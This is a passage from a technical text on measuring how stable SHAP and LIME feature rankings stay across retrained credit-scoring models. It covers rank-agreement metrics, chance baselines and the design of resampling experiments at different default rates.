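The fraction $(P^2-1)/12$ is the variance of a rank drawn at random from 1 to $P$, so it is also the expected value of $V$ for shuffled lists. Dividing $V$ by this fraction gives a scale on which 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the level expected by chance. For the five features, the fraction is 2 and the scaled value is $0.533/2 = 0.267$, which is 1 minus the mean Spearman correlation of 0.733.

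After the correction, the same average variance can indicate very different levels of agreement, depending on the number of features. For ten features, an average variance of 4 is about half the chance value of 8.25 and corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.52. For 20 features, the chance value is 33.25, and the same variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. The equation also shows that full-depth SRA, Kendall's W and the mean Spearman correlation contain the same information, so reporting all three provides no more evidence about stability than reporting one.

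Because the equation is linear, it still holds after averaging over applicants. This is an advantage of the variance version of SRA, since an average of square roots cannot be converted exactly. At shallower depths, though, the chance value depends on the number of runs as well as the number of features, as with the 2.70 at depth 1 in the earlier table. It is easiest to find by simulation.

Rescaling does not remove the influence of unimportant features. Suppose only five of a model's 47 features matter. The mean Spearman correlation between runs is 0.999 if those five are in random order in every run and the other 42 keep their ranks, but 0.29 if the five keep their ranks and the other 42 are in random order. An applicant who sees only the main reasons for a refusal would find the explanations less stable in the first case, despite its higher correlation.

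*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, which uses 47 features, shows a milder form of this. Between retrained models, the mean correlation of global SHAP rankings was 0.917 for logistic regression and 0.76 to 0.79 for two types of tree ensemble. By the equation above, ranks typically differed from their average by about 3.9 places for logistic regression and 6.2 to 6.6 for the trees. The paper attributes the trees' lower agreement to the many features with importance near zero, and the trees were in fact more consistent about the top five. A long tail of unimportant features can also raise the correlation. In the same study, correlations between different types of model were 0.83 to 0.98, largely because the same features had little importance in all of them. Measures that use only the top of the list, or give it more weight, limit the effect of the tail.

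### Two kinds of chance agreement

Ekstrøm and colleagues propose two reference levels for judging an SRA curve. The simpler one represents unrelated lists and comes from shuffling every list independently and recalculating SRA many times. Legendre tests W with the same kind of shuffling. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets, counting the real one, in which W is at least as high as observed. For the five features and three runs, the exact p-value is about 0.015. The usual chi-squared approximation gives 0.043, which fits Legendre's finding that the approximation is too conservative when there are few lists.

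Retrained models share an algorithm and have overlapping training data, so we would expect their rankings to agree more than shuffled lists do. A test against shuffled lists is therefore very easy to pass. With 25 runs and 20 features, a mean Spearman correlation of only about 0.02 is significant at the 5% level. Shuffled lists are useful for showing how much agreement to expect by chance, but a significant result does not mean that the explanations are stable.

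The other reference level comes from shuffling the outcomes, so that each loan gets the repayment record of another loan. The features keep their distributions and their correlations with one another but no longer predict repayment. One then repeats the whole procedure, from training to ranking. Any agreement that remains comes from the method and the features.

Ekstrøm and colleagues compared the two levels on a dataset of 38 tumour samples and 3,051 genes, which they ranked with four statistical methods. Across 400 repetitions of each, shuffled outcomes gave better agreement than shuffled lists, because the methods tended to pick the same genes even when the associations were spurious. The real rankings agreed better than either shuffled version. When the comparison used only the top 20 genes from each method, agreement was better than chance for at most the top one or two genes.

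Comparison with shuffled outcomes matters even more for explanations of individual predictions, because a SHAP ranking depends on the applicant as well as the model. The second applicant in the opening section is three standard deviations above average in missed payments and half a standard deviation from average in debt ratio and income. If a linear model's three weights were pure noise, drawn independently from the same normal distribution, missed payments would still rank first for this applicant in about 85% of runs, compared with 33% for shuffled lists. High agreement about this applicant is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything stable.

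To apply the idea to retraining, one would shuffle the outcomes once, draw all $J$ training samples from the shuffled data, and repeat this for many shuffles. The training samples then overlap as much as in the real experiment. The drawback is the amount of computation, since 400 shuffles with 25 runs each require training 10,000 models for each setting. As Ekstrøm and colleagues note, the method also needs the original data, whereas shuffling lists requires only the published rankings.

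Either reference gives a p-value at each depth, which is the share of reference curves at or below the observed one. Checking many depths makes a false alarm more likely, so the R package includes an overall test based on the largest gap between the observed curve and the average reference curve. This test ignores the direction of the gap, so a significant result can also mean that the lists agree unusually badly.

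Neither reference tests whether a ranking is correct. Ekstrøm and colleagues also ranked patients by their predicted risk of ovarian cancer, using models trained on 1,000 subsamples of other patients. One version of ridge regression gave the most consistent rankings, but its median AUC (the probability that a patient with a malignant tumour ranks above one with a benign tumour) was 0.49, no better than chance.

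### Ties and partial lists

All the formulas so far assume that every feature has its own rank. This assumption often fails for tree-based models, where many attributions can be exactly zero, and for versions of LIME that select a few features and drop the rest. Many sorting routines leave tied features in column order, so features tied at zero get the same ranks in every run for a reason unrelated to the model.

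Ekstrøm and colleagues treat such lists as partial. If a list ranks only its top $m$ items, they assign ranks $m+1$ to $P$ at random to the other items. They repeat the random assignment many times, calculate SRA each time and average the curves. They decided against giving all unranked items the same average rank because this would overstate the agreement on items missing from several lists.

That argument is sound for published top-ten lists, where the other items have an order that nobody has reported. It is weaker for attributions of zero, which are known to be equal. Suppose three runs all rank the same feature first and the same feature second, and give the remaining three features attributions of exactly zero. The explanations agree completely, but filling in the last three places at random gives an average variance of 0.4 at full depth, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation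 of 0.8. Average ranks put all three features in fourth place every time, so the variance is 0.

Kendall's W needs a correction when it uses average ranks. Legendre subtracts $J\,T$ from the denominator, where $T$ is the sum of $t^3 - t$ over every group of $t$ tied features in every run. In this example, each run has one group of three, so $T = 3 \times 24 = 72$. The correction reduces the denominator from 1,080 to 864 and raises W from 0.8 to 1. Average ranks with this correction are therefore better for true zeros, and random filling is better for truncated lists.

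Random filling also affects how to read the curve. In the ovarian cancer data, lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, kept a median of 33 of the 5,000 predictors in one version and 14 in another. The SRA curves levelled off at about those depths only because the ranks beyond them were random. Ekstrøm and colleagues recommend looking only at depths where at least one list has a real entry. *A Comparative Study of Data-Driven Models for Travel Destination Characterization* objects that random filling takes a lot of computation and that the filled-in ranks are pure noise.

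The R package averages the variances over the random fillings and then takes the square root, whereas the 2015 paper averages the square roots, which gives an equal or lower value. By default, the package fills in the missing ranks only once, so the result for partial lists depends on a single random draw unless the user raises that number.

Neither treatment of ties helps when a feature's attribution is zero in some runs and barely above zero in others. Suppose there are 20 features and each run gives five of them a non-zero attribution. If a feature is fifth with a tiny attribution in one run and has an attribution of exactly zero in the next, it ties with 14 others for places 6 to 20 and gets their average rank of 13. It drops eight places although its attribution has hardly changed.

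Values close to zero cause similar trouble even without ties. For ridge regression, which rarely makes coefficients exactly zero, Ekstrøm and colleagues found more disagreement at the top of the list than further down. They attributed this to the many almost equal coefficients near zero. The curve took its usual shape once they treated coefficients below a threshold as unranked. They give the threshold as the lowest 0.1%, which is only five of the 5,000 predictors. Shuffling the last five places moves no predictor by more than four ranks, too little to reshape the curve, so the threshold they used was probably higher.

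A threshold is still a sensible remedy for SHAP and LIME. An analyst could treat every attribution smaller than, say, half a percentage point of risk as zero and give those features the same average rank. The analyst has to fix the threshold before looking at the results, because a high enough threshold would tie all the features and make any model look stable.

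## Agreement on the most important features

A correlation between two full feature rankings can stay high even when retraining replaces every feature at the top. If a model has 20 features and the three most important swap places with the next three, the Spearman correlation is still 0.96, but an applicant who sees only the top three reasons for a refusal gets three new ones.

People who use explanations mostly look at the top features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one called the top features "the most critical piece of information", and they typically looked at the first 5 to 10. Nineteen cared about the sign of the top features, and 18 cared about their order. The interviews were about differences between the explanations that SHAP, LIME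 and other methods give for one model, but the measures that Krishna and colleagues built from them work just as well for comparing two runs of one method.

### Top-k overlap and Jaccard similarity

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two runs have in common. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement. Jaccard similarity instead divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top $k$. If $T_j$ and $T_l$ are the top-k sets of runs $j$ and $l$,

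$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_j \cap T_l|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|T_j \cap T_l|}{|T_j \cup T_l|}$$

The five features from the previous sections are ranked D B C A E in run 1, D C B A E in run 2 and C D A B E in run 3. The top-2 sets are therefore {D, B}, {D, C} and {C, D}. The sets for runs 1 and 2 share only D, out of three features that appear in either set, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. The similarity is also 1/3 for runs 1 and 3, and 1 for runs 2 and 3 because order within a set does not count.

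For any single pair of runs, Jaccard similarity equals $o/(2-o)$, where $o$ is the overlap, so each measure can be calculated from the other. Averages over many pairs can still rank models differently. If one of model X's top three features changes in every comparison, its average overlap is 0.67 and its average Jaccard similarity is 0.5. If all three of model Y's top features stay the same in 60% of comparisons and all three change in the rest, both of its averages are 0.6. Model X is therefore more stable than model Y by overlap but less stable by Jaccard similarity.

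### Rank-biased overlap

Both measures have a sharp cutoff. With $k = 3$, a swap between third and fourth place counts, and a swap between first and second does not. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which averages the overlap over all depths and gives the top more weight. It imagines a reader who starts at the top of both lists and, after each place, goes on to the next with probability $p$. If $A_d$ is the overlap at depth $d$, the version for complete lists of $P$ features is

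$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{P} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^P$$

The last term accounts for readers who continue past the end of the list, where the overlap is always 1. A low $p$ concentrates the weight at the top of the list, and the average reader stops at depth $1/(1-p)$.

Runs 1 and 3 have overlaps of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1 at the five depths. With $p = 0.5$, these get weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031, and RBO is 0.33.

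| Runs | Top-2 overlap | Top-2 Jaccard | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.8 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.8 |

Runs 2 and 3 agree most by the top-2 measures, but runs 1 and 2 agree most by RBO because they have the same top feature.

A high RBO does not necessarily mean good agreement. For randomly shuffled lists of $P$ features, the overlap at depth $d$ averages $d/P$, and the expected RBO is $(1-p^P)/(P(1-p))$. With five features and $p = 0.8$, that is 0.67, so the 0.68 for runs 1 and 3 is about what chance would give. Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/P$, which makes the average reading depth equal to the length of the list. With ten features, this setting gives shuffled lists an average RBO of 0.65. For applicants who see three reasons, $p = 2/3$ would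 be closer to how they read.

### Order and sign within the top k

Krishna and colleagues define three stricter versions of feature agreement. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same rank in both lists. Sign agreement counts shared features whose attributions have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. All three divide the count by $k$. The table shows an invented applicant's top four features in two runs, with attributions in percentage points.

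| Place | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio, +9 | Debt ratio, +8 |
| 2 | Missed payments, +6 | Loan amount, +5 |
| 3 | Income, −4 | Income, +4 |
| 4 | Loan amount, +3 | Age, +3 |

The runs share three of their top four features (debt ratio, income and loan amount), so feature agreement is 0.75. Debt ratio and income keep their ranks, so rank agreement is 0.5. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because income changes sign. Only debt ratio keeps both its rank and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25.

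Rank agreement can exaggerate a small change. If a new feature enters at the top of a list of five and pushes the others down one place, rank agreement falls to 0 even though four of the original five features remain. RBO handles this case better because it compares the sets of features at each depth and doesn't require exact positions to match.

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, used sign agreement and two all-or-nothing measures on retrained neural networks. Consistent direction is the share of applicants for whom every feature in either top k has the same sign in both models. Signed-set agreement is the share for whom both top-k sets contain the same features with the same signs. For a loan dataset with 23 features, Meyer and colleagues trained a network, retrained it from the same starting weights on data with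 a little random noise, and compared the top five features:

| Method | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

SHAP and LIME are about equally stable by sign agreement, but SHAP is far more stable by consistent direction. SHAP's signed-set agreement of 0.09 is low compared with its other scores, but a single replaced feature is enough to fail that test. For most applicants, the retrained network gave a different set of five reasons without reversing the direction of any of them.

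### Correcting for chance

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $P$ overlap by a fraction $k/P$ on average. For the top five, this is 0.11 with 47 features and 0.5 with ten, so an overlap of 0.6 is strong agreement in the first case and close to chance in the second. In data on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6. Rank agreement looks worse partly because its chance level is much lower, at $1/P$.

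Jaccard similarity has the same problem. For two random selections from a list of ten features, it averages 0.10 when each selection contains one feature and 0.82 when each contains nine. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 measures of how consistently an algorithm selects features across different samples of data. None had all five properties they wanted, and Jaccard similarity lacked only the correction for chance.

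Their own measure starts from $\pi_p$, the share of the $J$ runs in which feature $p$ is in the top $k$. A stable feature is nearly always in or nearly always out, so its variance across runs is small. The measure compares the average variance with the value expected from random sets:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p v_p}{\frac{k}{P}\left(1-\frac{k}{P}\right)}, \qquad v_p = \frac{J}{J-1}\,\pi_p(1-\pi_p)$$

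The measure is 1 if all sets are identical and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, D is in the top two in every run, C in two runs and B in one. B and C each have a variance of 1/3 and the other three features have none, so the average over the five features is 0.133. Random sets would give $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the measure is $1 - 0.133/0.24 = 0.44$.

When every set has the same size, this equals an earlier index by Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, which rescales the average overlap directly:

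$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/P}{1 - k/P} = \frac{0.667-0.4}{0.6} = 0.44$$

The version by Nogueira and colleagues also works when the sets vary in size, using the average size in place of $k$, which is useful for forms of LIME that choose how many features to keep. They show that it equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, so existing methods for confidence intervals apply. They also adopt a scale for kappa on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These thresholds are conventions and were not derived from what an applicant or regulator would tolerate.

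For a fixed $k$, the correction does not affect comparisons between two models on the same dataset, because it rescales both overlaps in the same way. It matters for comparisons between datasets or between values of $k$. Like shuffled rankings, random sets are a lenient baseline, because the top features of models that share most of their training data should easily overlap more than random sets do.

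All these measures treat two nearly interchangeable features as completely different. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give partial credit when one feature replaces a similar one. Across all 16,384 possible pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features, the adjusted measures gave very different stability scores from an unadjusted one. Partial credit makes sense for finding out what information a model uses. It makes less sense for explaining a decision to an applicant, because "your income is too low" and "your debts are too high" are different reasons, however closely the two features correlate.

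### The flip rate of two features

Sometimes the question is only whether one feature outranks another. Among the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 16 looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. The flip rate is the probability that a retrained model orders two features opposite to their average order. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between their importances and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap across runs. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, Caraker and colleagues show that

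$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the debt ratio leads income by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the flip rate is $\Phi(-0.8)$, or 21%.

Two random runs disagree about the order of two features more often than one run disagrees with the average order. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them reverses the average order. If each run has a 21% chance of reversing it, this happens with probability $2 \times 0.21 \times 0.79 = 33\%$. Both rates reach their maximum of 50% when the average gap between the features is zero. Averaged over all pairs of features, the rate of disagreement between two runs is $(1-\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the mean Kendall correlation between runs.

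The standard deviation $\sigma$ has to be calculated from the gap in each run, because the two features' separate standard deviations do not determine it. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.035 and they vary independently, $\sigma$ is 0.05. If one always gains exactly what the other loses, $\sigma$ is 0.07 and the flip rate rises from 21% to 28%.

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half a standard deviation. For gaps between 0.5 and 1, for example, the predicted and observed flip rates were both 23%. About half of the pairs had gaps below 0.5, and for those the formula predicted a flip rate of 40%, but the observed rate was 18%.

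One likely reason is that small gaps are often far from normally distributed. For example, if one feature has an importance of 1 in a tenth of the runs and 0 in the rest, and another is always 0, the average gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The formula then gives a flip rate of 37%, although the order never reverses. Caraker and colleagues bound the error for such cases, but with their constant the bound is never below 0.47, which barely constrains a rate between 0 and 0.5.

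It is therefore safer to count flips directly and use the formula only for planning. Caraker and colleagues measure the flip rate as the share of runs in the less common order. With few runs, this estimate tends to be too low because the share cannot exceed half. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate averages 31% with five runs and 42% with 25.

### When the choice of metric changes the verdict

Hwang and colleagues show how far the metrics can diverge on Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset with ten features. They explained predictions for 9,000 applicants five times with SHAP, drawing 100 new background rows each time. They kept the model fixed, so their result concerns the metrics and explainer noise, not retraining. For each pair of runs, they checked whether the difference between the explanations exceeded a reference level. With Euclidean distance, the share of differences above that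 level rounded to 0% for every model. With top-3 Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity), it was between 10% and 65%, depending on the model and how they sampled the background rows.

The reference for Euclidean distance is the typical distance between two random splits of a total attribution of 0.4. Hwang and colleagues drew the splits from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that a third of the features get 60% to 80% of the total on average. For ten features, the lowest reference distance in the range they tried is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Only 6.7% of borrowers in this dataset had serious payment problems, so most predicted risks are small, and few explanations could differ by that much.

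For rankings, the reference comes from the Mallows model, which generates random variations on one central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of feature pairs whose order is reversed from the central ranking. At $q = 0$ every ranking matches the central one, and as $q$ approaches 1 all rankings become equally likely. Two neighbouring features swap with probability $q/(1+q)$. Hwang and colleagues used values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, which give swap rates of 23% to 33%, because these roughly matched the variation they observed. They simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings for each value and used the lowest average Jaccard distance as the threshold.

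The two thresholds are not equally strict. Replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so any change in which features make up the top three exceeds the Jaccard threshold. To exceed the Euclidean threshold, two explanations have to differ as much as unrelated random ones. Part of the contrast between 0% and 65% therefore comes from this difference in thresholds.

Part of the contrast between stable attribution values and unstable rankings is real. For a transformer network, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of comparisons with randomly sampled background rows, a figure that can be interpreted without a reference value. When attributions are small and close together, tiny changes in value can reorder them. The explanations may therefore be stable enough for someone who uses the attribution values, but not for an applicant who receives a ranked list of reasons.

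*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* found that when models were retrained, logistic regression had more stable global SHAP rankings over all 47 features than the tree ensembles, but the tree ensembles had more stable top fives. The mean Jaccard similarity of the top fives was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, higher than for any other model, and only 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Full rankings from different types of model were highly correlated, but the mean Jaccard similarity of their top fives was 0.44, and one pair of models had only one top-five feature in common.

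The choice of $k$ probably affects these numbers too. The tree ensembles relied mainly on four numerical features: quantity, unit price, weight and value. If those four always fill the first four places, an average of 0.80 means that the fifth feature was the same in 40% of comparisons, and a top-4 comparison would show perfect agreement. On another dataset, German Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the share of comparisons with a changed top-k set rose from 14% for $k = 2$ to 46% for $k = 5$, again with a fixed model. An analyst who chooses $k$ after seeing such results can make the same model look stable or unstable, so it is better to set $k$ in advance to the number of features the reader will see.

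## The experiment: fixed test set, resampled training data and a separate tuning round

The metrics in the last three sections all start from a table of attributions, and what they measure depends on how an experiment fills that table. Ballegeer and colleagues print their procedure as an algorithm, adapted from a 2024 study by Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan. For each of their four loan datasets, it works like this:

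1. Set aside 300 test applicants, with the same share of defaulters as the whole dataset.
2. Choose one of eight models and one of eight default rates from 1% to 30%.
3. Draw a training sample with that default rate from the remaining rows.
4. Preprocess the training sample and the test applicants.
5. In the first iteration only, choose the hyperparameters by 5-fold cross-validation: split the sample into five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and rotate.
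6. Train the model with those hyperparameters.
7. Fit SHAP and LIME to the training sample and explain all 300 test applicants.
8. Repeat steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 until there are 25 runs.
9. Calculate the coefficient of variation and sequential rank agreement for each applicant.
10. Return to step 2 for the next model or default rate.

Setting the applicants aside at the start gives each of them 25 comparable explanations and keeps them out of every training sample. A model can partly memorize its training rows, so an applicant's explanation could change simply because they were in the training data in some runs and not in others.

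Matching the share of defaulters matters because defaulters are rare. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.74% of borrowers default, so a random test set of 300 could easily have from 12 to 28 defaulters. Stratified sampling fixes the number at 20. The size of 300 is a compromise between sample size and computing time. Eight models, eight default rates, 25 runs and four datasets require 6,400 trained models, and explaining each model's predictions for 300 people with two methods requires 3.84 million explanations.

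Only 20 of the 300 applicants defaulted, so the average stability mostly describes applicants whom the lender would accept. A study of refusal reasons should report results for high-risk applicants separately or include more of them.

The training samples are all the same size because models usually become more stable with more data, and if the size varied, that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the default rate. The hyperparameters are fixed so that a change between runs comes from the data or the random seed. Preprocessing comes after resampling because a lender that refits its model would also recalculate averages and standard deviations from the new loans.

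Four of the eight models are cost-sensitive versions of the other four, and weight each mistake by the money it would lose. Part of that cost depends on the default rate, which Ballegeer and colleagues keep at its original value in the cost calculation for every training sample. Otherwise, the costs used to train a model on 1% defaulters would treat alternative borrowers as almost risk-free, and the model would refuse too many people.

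The algorithm draws new training samples inside the loop over models, so two models may be trained on different samples. It is better to draw the samples once and use them for every model, so that no model looks more stable just because its samples happened to be more similar to each other. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of pairing to compare the accuracy of two algorithms.

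### Fixed and varying test sets

Changing the test rows between runs can make global rankings look less stable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs) and called a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%. They found 162 unstable pairs (37%) when each model had its own train-test split, compared with 102 (23%) when the test set was fixed.

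They conclude that the model accounts for about 63% of the instability (102/162) and the changing test rows for the rest. But the models with the fixed test set also shared training rows and differed only in their seeds, while the other models had different training rows. Some of the gap between 23% and 37% may therefore be real retraining instability. To isolate the effect of the test rows, one would set aside a common test set first, train on different samples of the remaining rows, and explain each model on both the common rows and a changing set.

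For explanations of individual predictions, a fixed test set is unavoidable, because the metrics compare the same person's attributions across runs.

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, kept the trained model and changed the test rows, whereas this experiment keeps the test set and changes the training data. They drew 30 samples of 200 transactions from the test set, ranked the features by SHAP importance in each, and calculated Kendall's W over the 30 rankings. XGBoost scored 0.99 and a recurrent neural network 0.50. They call the XGBoost explanations suitable for the documentation that American bank supervisors expect.

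Their experiment measures whether 200 transactions are enough to rank the features of one model. It cannot detect whether the ranking changes when the model is retrained. In the opening example, almost any 200 applicants would give the same global ranking for model A, so its W would be close to 1. Model B's W would also be close to 1, even though its most important feature is different from model A's.

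The number of test rows matters for anyone who reports global rankings, since too few would add noise. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared global SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 rows with a reference ranking from up to 600, and found that the ranking was already stable at the small sizes. A test set of 300 rows is therefore probably large enough for global importance, at least on similar data.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing the test set when comparing the accuracy of algorithms, because an accuracy score is an estimate for the whole population and a single test set may happen to be easy or hard. Retraining stability for a given applicant doesn't depend on the choice of test set, but the average over 300 applicants does. One can keep the test set fixed within an experiment and repeat the experiment with a few other test sets. Chen and colleagues did this five times, with 200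 applicants each time.

### How much two training samples overlap

Retraining on nearly the same rows will usually give nearly the same model. The way an experiment resamples the data therefore partly determines how stable the explanations look. Suppose each run draws a share $q$ of the $N$ available rows without replacement. Two runs then have a share $q$ of their rows in common, on average. For a simple average, such as mean income, the variance between runs is

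$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{s^2}{N}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of income between people. The second factor, $s^2/N$, is the variance one would get from completely new samples of $N$ people. The first factor shows how far the experiment exaggerates or understates it.

| Training data in each run | Rows shared by two runs | Variance compared with new samples of size N |
|---|---|---|
| All rows, new seed | 100% | 0 |
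| 90% subsample | 90% | 0.11 |
| 80% subsample | 80% | 0.25 |
| 50% subsample | 50% | 1 |
| Bootstrap | 63% of distinct rows | 1 |

A bootstrap sample consists of $N$ rows drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37% do not appear. The table is exact only for averages. Attributions from a linear model with plenty of data should follow it fairly closely, but it is a rough guide for decision trees.

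By this calculation, an experiment with 80% subsamples understates the standard deviation by about half. This may explain why Caraker and colleagues found fewer unstable pairs of features in one experiment when they changed the training rows than when they changed the seed. They found 67 unstable pairs across 50 XGBoost models trained on the same rows with different seeds, and 45 across another 50 trained with the same seed on different 80% subsamples. The average Kendall correlation was also higher with different rows, at 0.46 against 0.39. Caraker and colleagues describe the instability from different rows as "comparable or greater", but only the highest flip rate was greater (0.51 against 0.47). The rows would probably have mattered more with new samples of full size.

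Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused more variation in accuracy than any other source they tested. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. However, their bootstrap changed the test rows along with the training rows, and the limited size of the test set was enough to explain most of the variation. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how much new training data changes a model, and even weaker evidence about how much it changes the model's explanations.

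The bootstrap gives the right amount of variation but creates duplicates, which can spoil the tuning. If cross-validation splits a bootstrap sample into five parts at random, about 55% of the rows in the scoring part have an identical copy in the training part, so tuning favours models that memorize. Keeping all copies of a row in the same part prevents this. Duplicates can also affect training itself. For example, if every leaf of a tree must contain at least five rows, five copies of one borrower are enough. Subsamples of 50% avoid both problems, but each model learns from half as much data and may be less accurate than the one the lender would use.

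### What changes with the default rate

Ballegeer and colleagues give every training sample the size

$$n = \frac{\text{number of defaulters}}{0.3}$$

This is the largest sample that can have a 30% default rate without repeating any defaulters. The next table shows what this limit means for the datasets after the 300 test applicants are removed.

| | Give Me Some Credit | VUB | Home Equity | South German Credit |
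|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows available for training | 112,615 | 18,367 | 5,660 | 700 |
| Defaulters among them | 7,590 | 3,113 | 1,129 | 210 |
| Sample size | 25,300 | 10,377 | 3,763 | 700 |
| Rows shared by two samples at 30% | 42% | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Defaulters in a sample at 1% | 253 | 104 | 38 | 7 |
| Defaulters shared by two samples at 1% | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Non-defaulters needed at 1% | 25,047 | 10,273 | 3,725 | 693 |
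| Non-defaulters available | 105,025 | 15,254 | 4,531 | 490 |

At a default rate of 30%, every sample contains every defaulter, and only the non-defaulters change between runs. At 1%, each sample contains one in thirty of the defaulters, and two samples have almost none in common. (The table assumes draws without replacement wherever there are enough rows.)

Lowering the default rate gives each model fewer defaulters to learn from, which is the effect the experiment is meant to measure. It also makes the defaulters differ more from run to run, which would make the attributions less stable even if scarcity had no effect.

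The formula for overlapping samples shows how large this second effect can be. If every run used new borrowers, the variance of the defaulters' average income in a sample would be 15 times as high at a default rate of 1% as at 15%, because there are one-fifteenth as many defaulters. With the experiment's overlapping samples, it is 29 times as high. At 30%, the variance is zero because the defaulters never change. The sampling scheme could therefore cause part of the rise in instability at low default rates, but probably not all of it, because a model trained on 38 defaulters is also less certain than one trained on 1,129.

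The sampling scheme doesn't work for the South German Credit dataset, which has only 1,000 rows, 30% of them defaulters. Sampling without replacement at a 30% default rate would select the entire training set, so all 25 runs would use identical data and any instability would come only from random seeds and explainer noise. Every default rate below 30% requires more than the 490 non-defaulters available. A 25% rate needs 525, and a 1% rate needs 693.

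Some non-defaulters must therefore appear more than once in this dataset, unless the experiment departed from the stated size. The article's main text does not state whether rows are drawn with replacement, but it does state that the chosen size retains all minority samples, which suggests that defaulters are not repeated at 30%. If non-defaulters are repeated, a sample at 1% has about 371 different non-defaulters, and one at 30% may have 490.

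The differences in overlap also make the datasets harder to compare. At 30%, two samples share 42% of their rows in Give Me Some Credit and 71% in Home Equity. The explanations for Home Equity could look more stable just because its samples overlap more.

Drawing with replacement, separately for defaulters and non-defaulters, solves most of these problems. The variance of an average then changes with the number of rows drawn as it would with new borrowers, and the small dataset no longer runs out of non-defaulters. This method does produce duplicate rows, which need the precautions above.

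Even then, the default rate and the number of defaulters change together, because the sample size is constant. An analyst could separate them by comparing two samples with the same number of defaulters but different default rates. In Give Me Some Credit, a sample of 25,300 rows at 1% and a sample of 843 rows at 30% both have 253 defaulters. If the explanations are about equally unstable in both, the likely cause is the small number of defaulters, and collecting more non-defaulters would not help.

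### Three ways to tune

The tuning round affects stability because it determines what kind of model the runs produce. For XGBoost, Ballegeer and colleagues try 48 combinations of settings, including tree depths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. For logistic regression, they try the L1 and L2 penalties on large weights. The L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. With two correlated features, it tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. The L2 penalty tends to share the weight between them. A study could therefore find more stable explanations only because the tuning round selected L2.

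Tuning once on the first sample, as Ballegeer and colleagues do, shows how stable the explanations are when the hyperparameters stay fixed. This matches a lender that refits its model every quarter without retuning it. But the first sample is also used for one of the 25 runs, so the hyperparameters suit that run slightly better than the others. Drawing a separate sample just for tuning avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

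A stricter option is to tune on separate rows that no run uses, so that the hyperparameters do not depend on the data in the experiment. This leaves fewer rows for the experiment, which is a trivial loss for Give Me Some Credit but a serious one for a training set of 700. The hyperparameters also still depend partly on luck, since a different tuning set might have led to different ones.

Chance affects tuning most at low default rates. A sample of the South German data at 1% has seven defaulters, so each of the five cross-validation folds contains one or two. Choosing between 48 hyperparameter combinations with so few defaulters is close to random. Ballegeer and colleagues tune again for each default rate, which gives each rate a suitable model. However, a jump in instability from one rate to the next could then come from a different tree depth or penalty as well as from the imbalance. Reporting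 the chosen hyperparameters for each rate would let readers check whether they changed.

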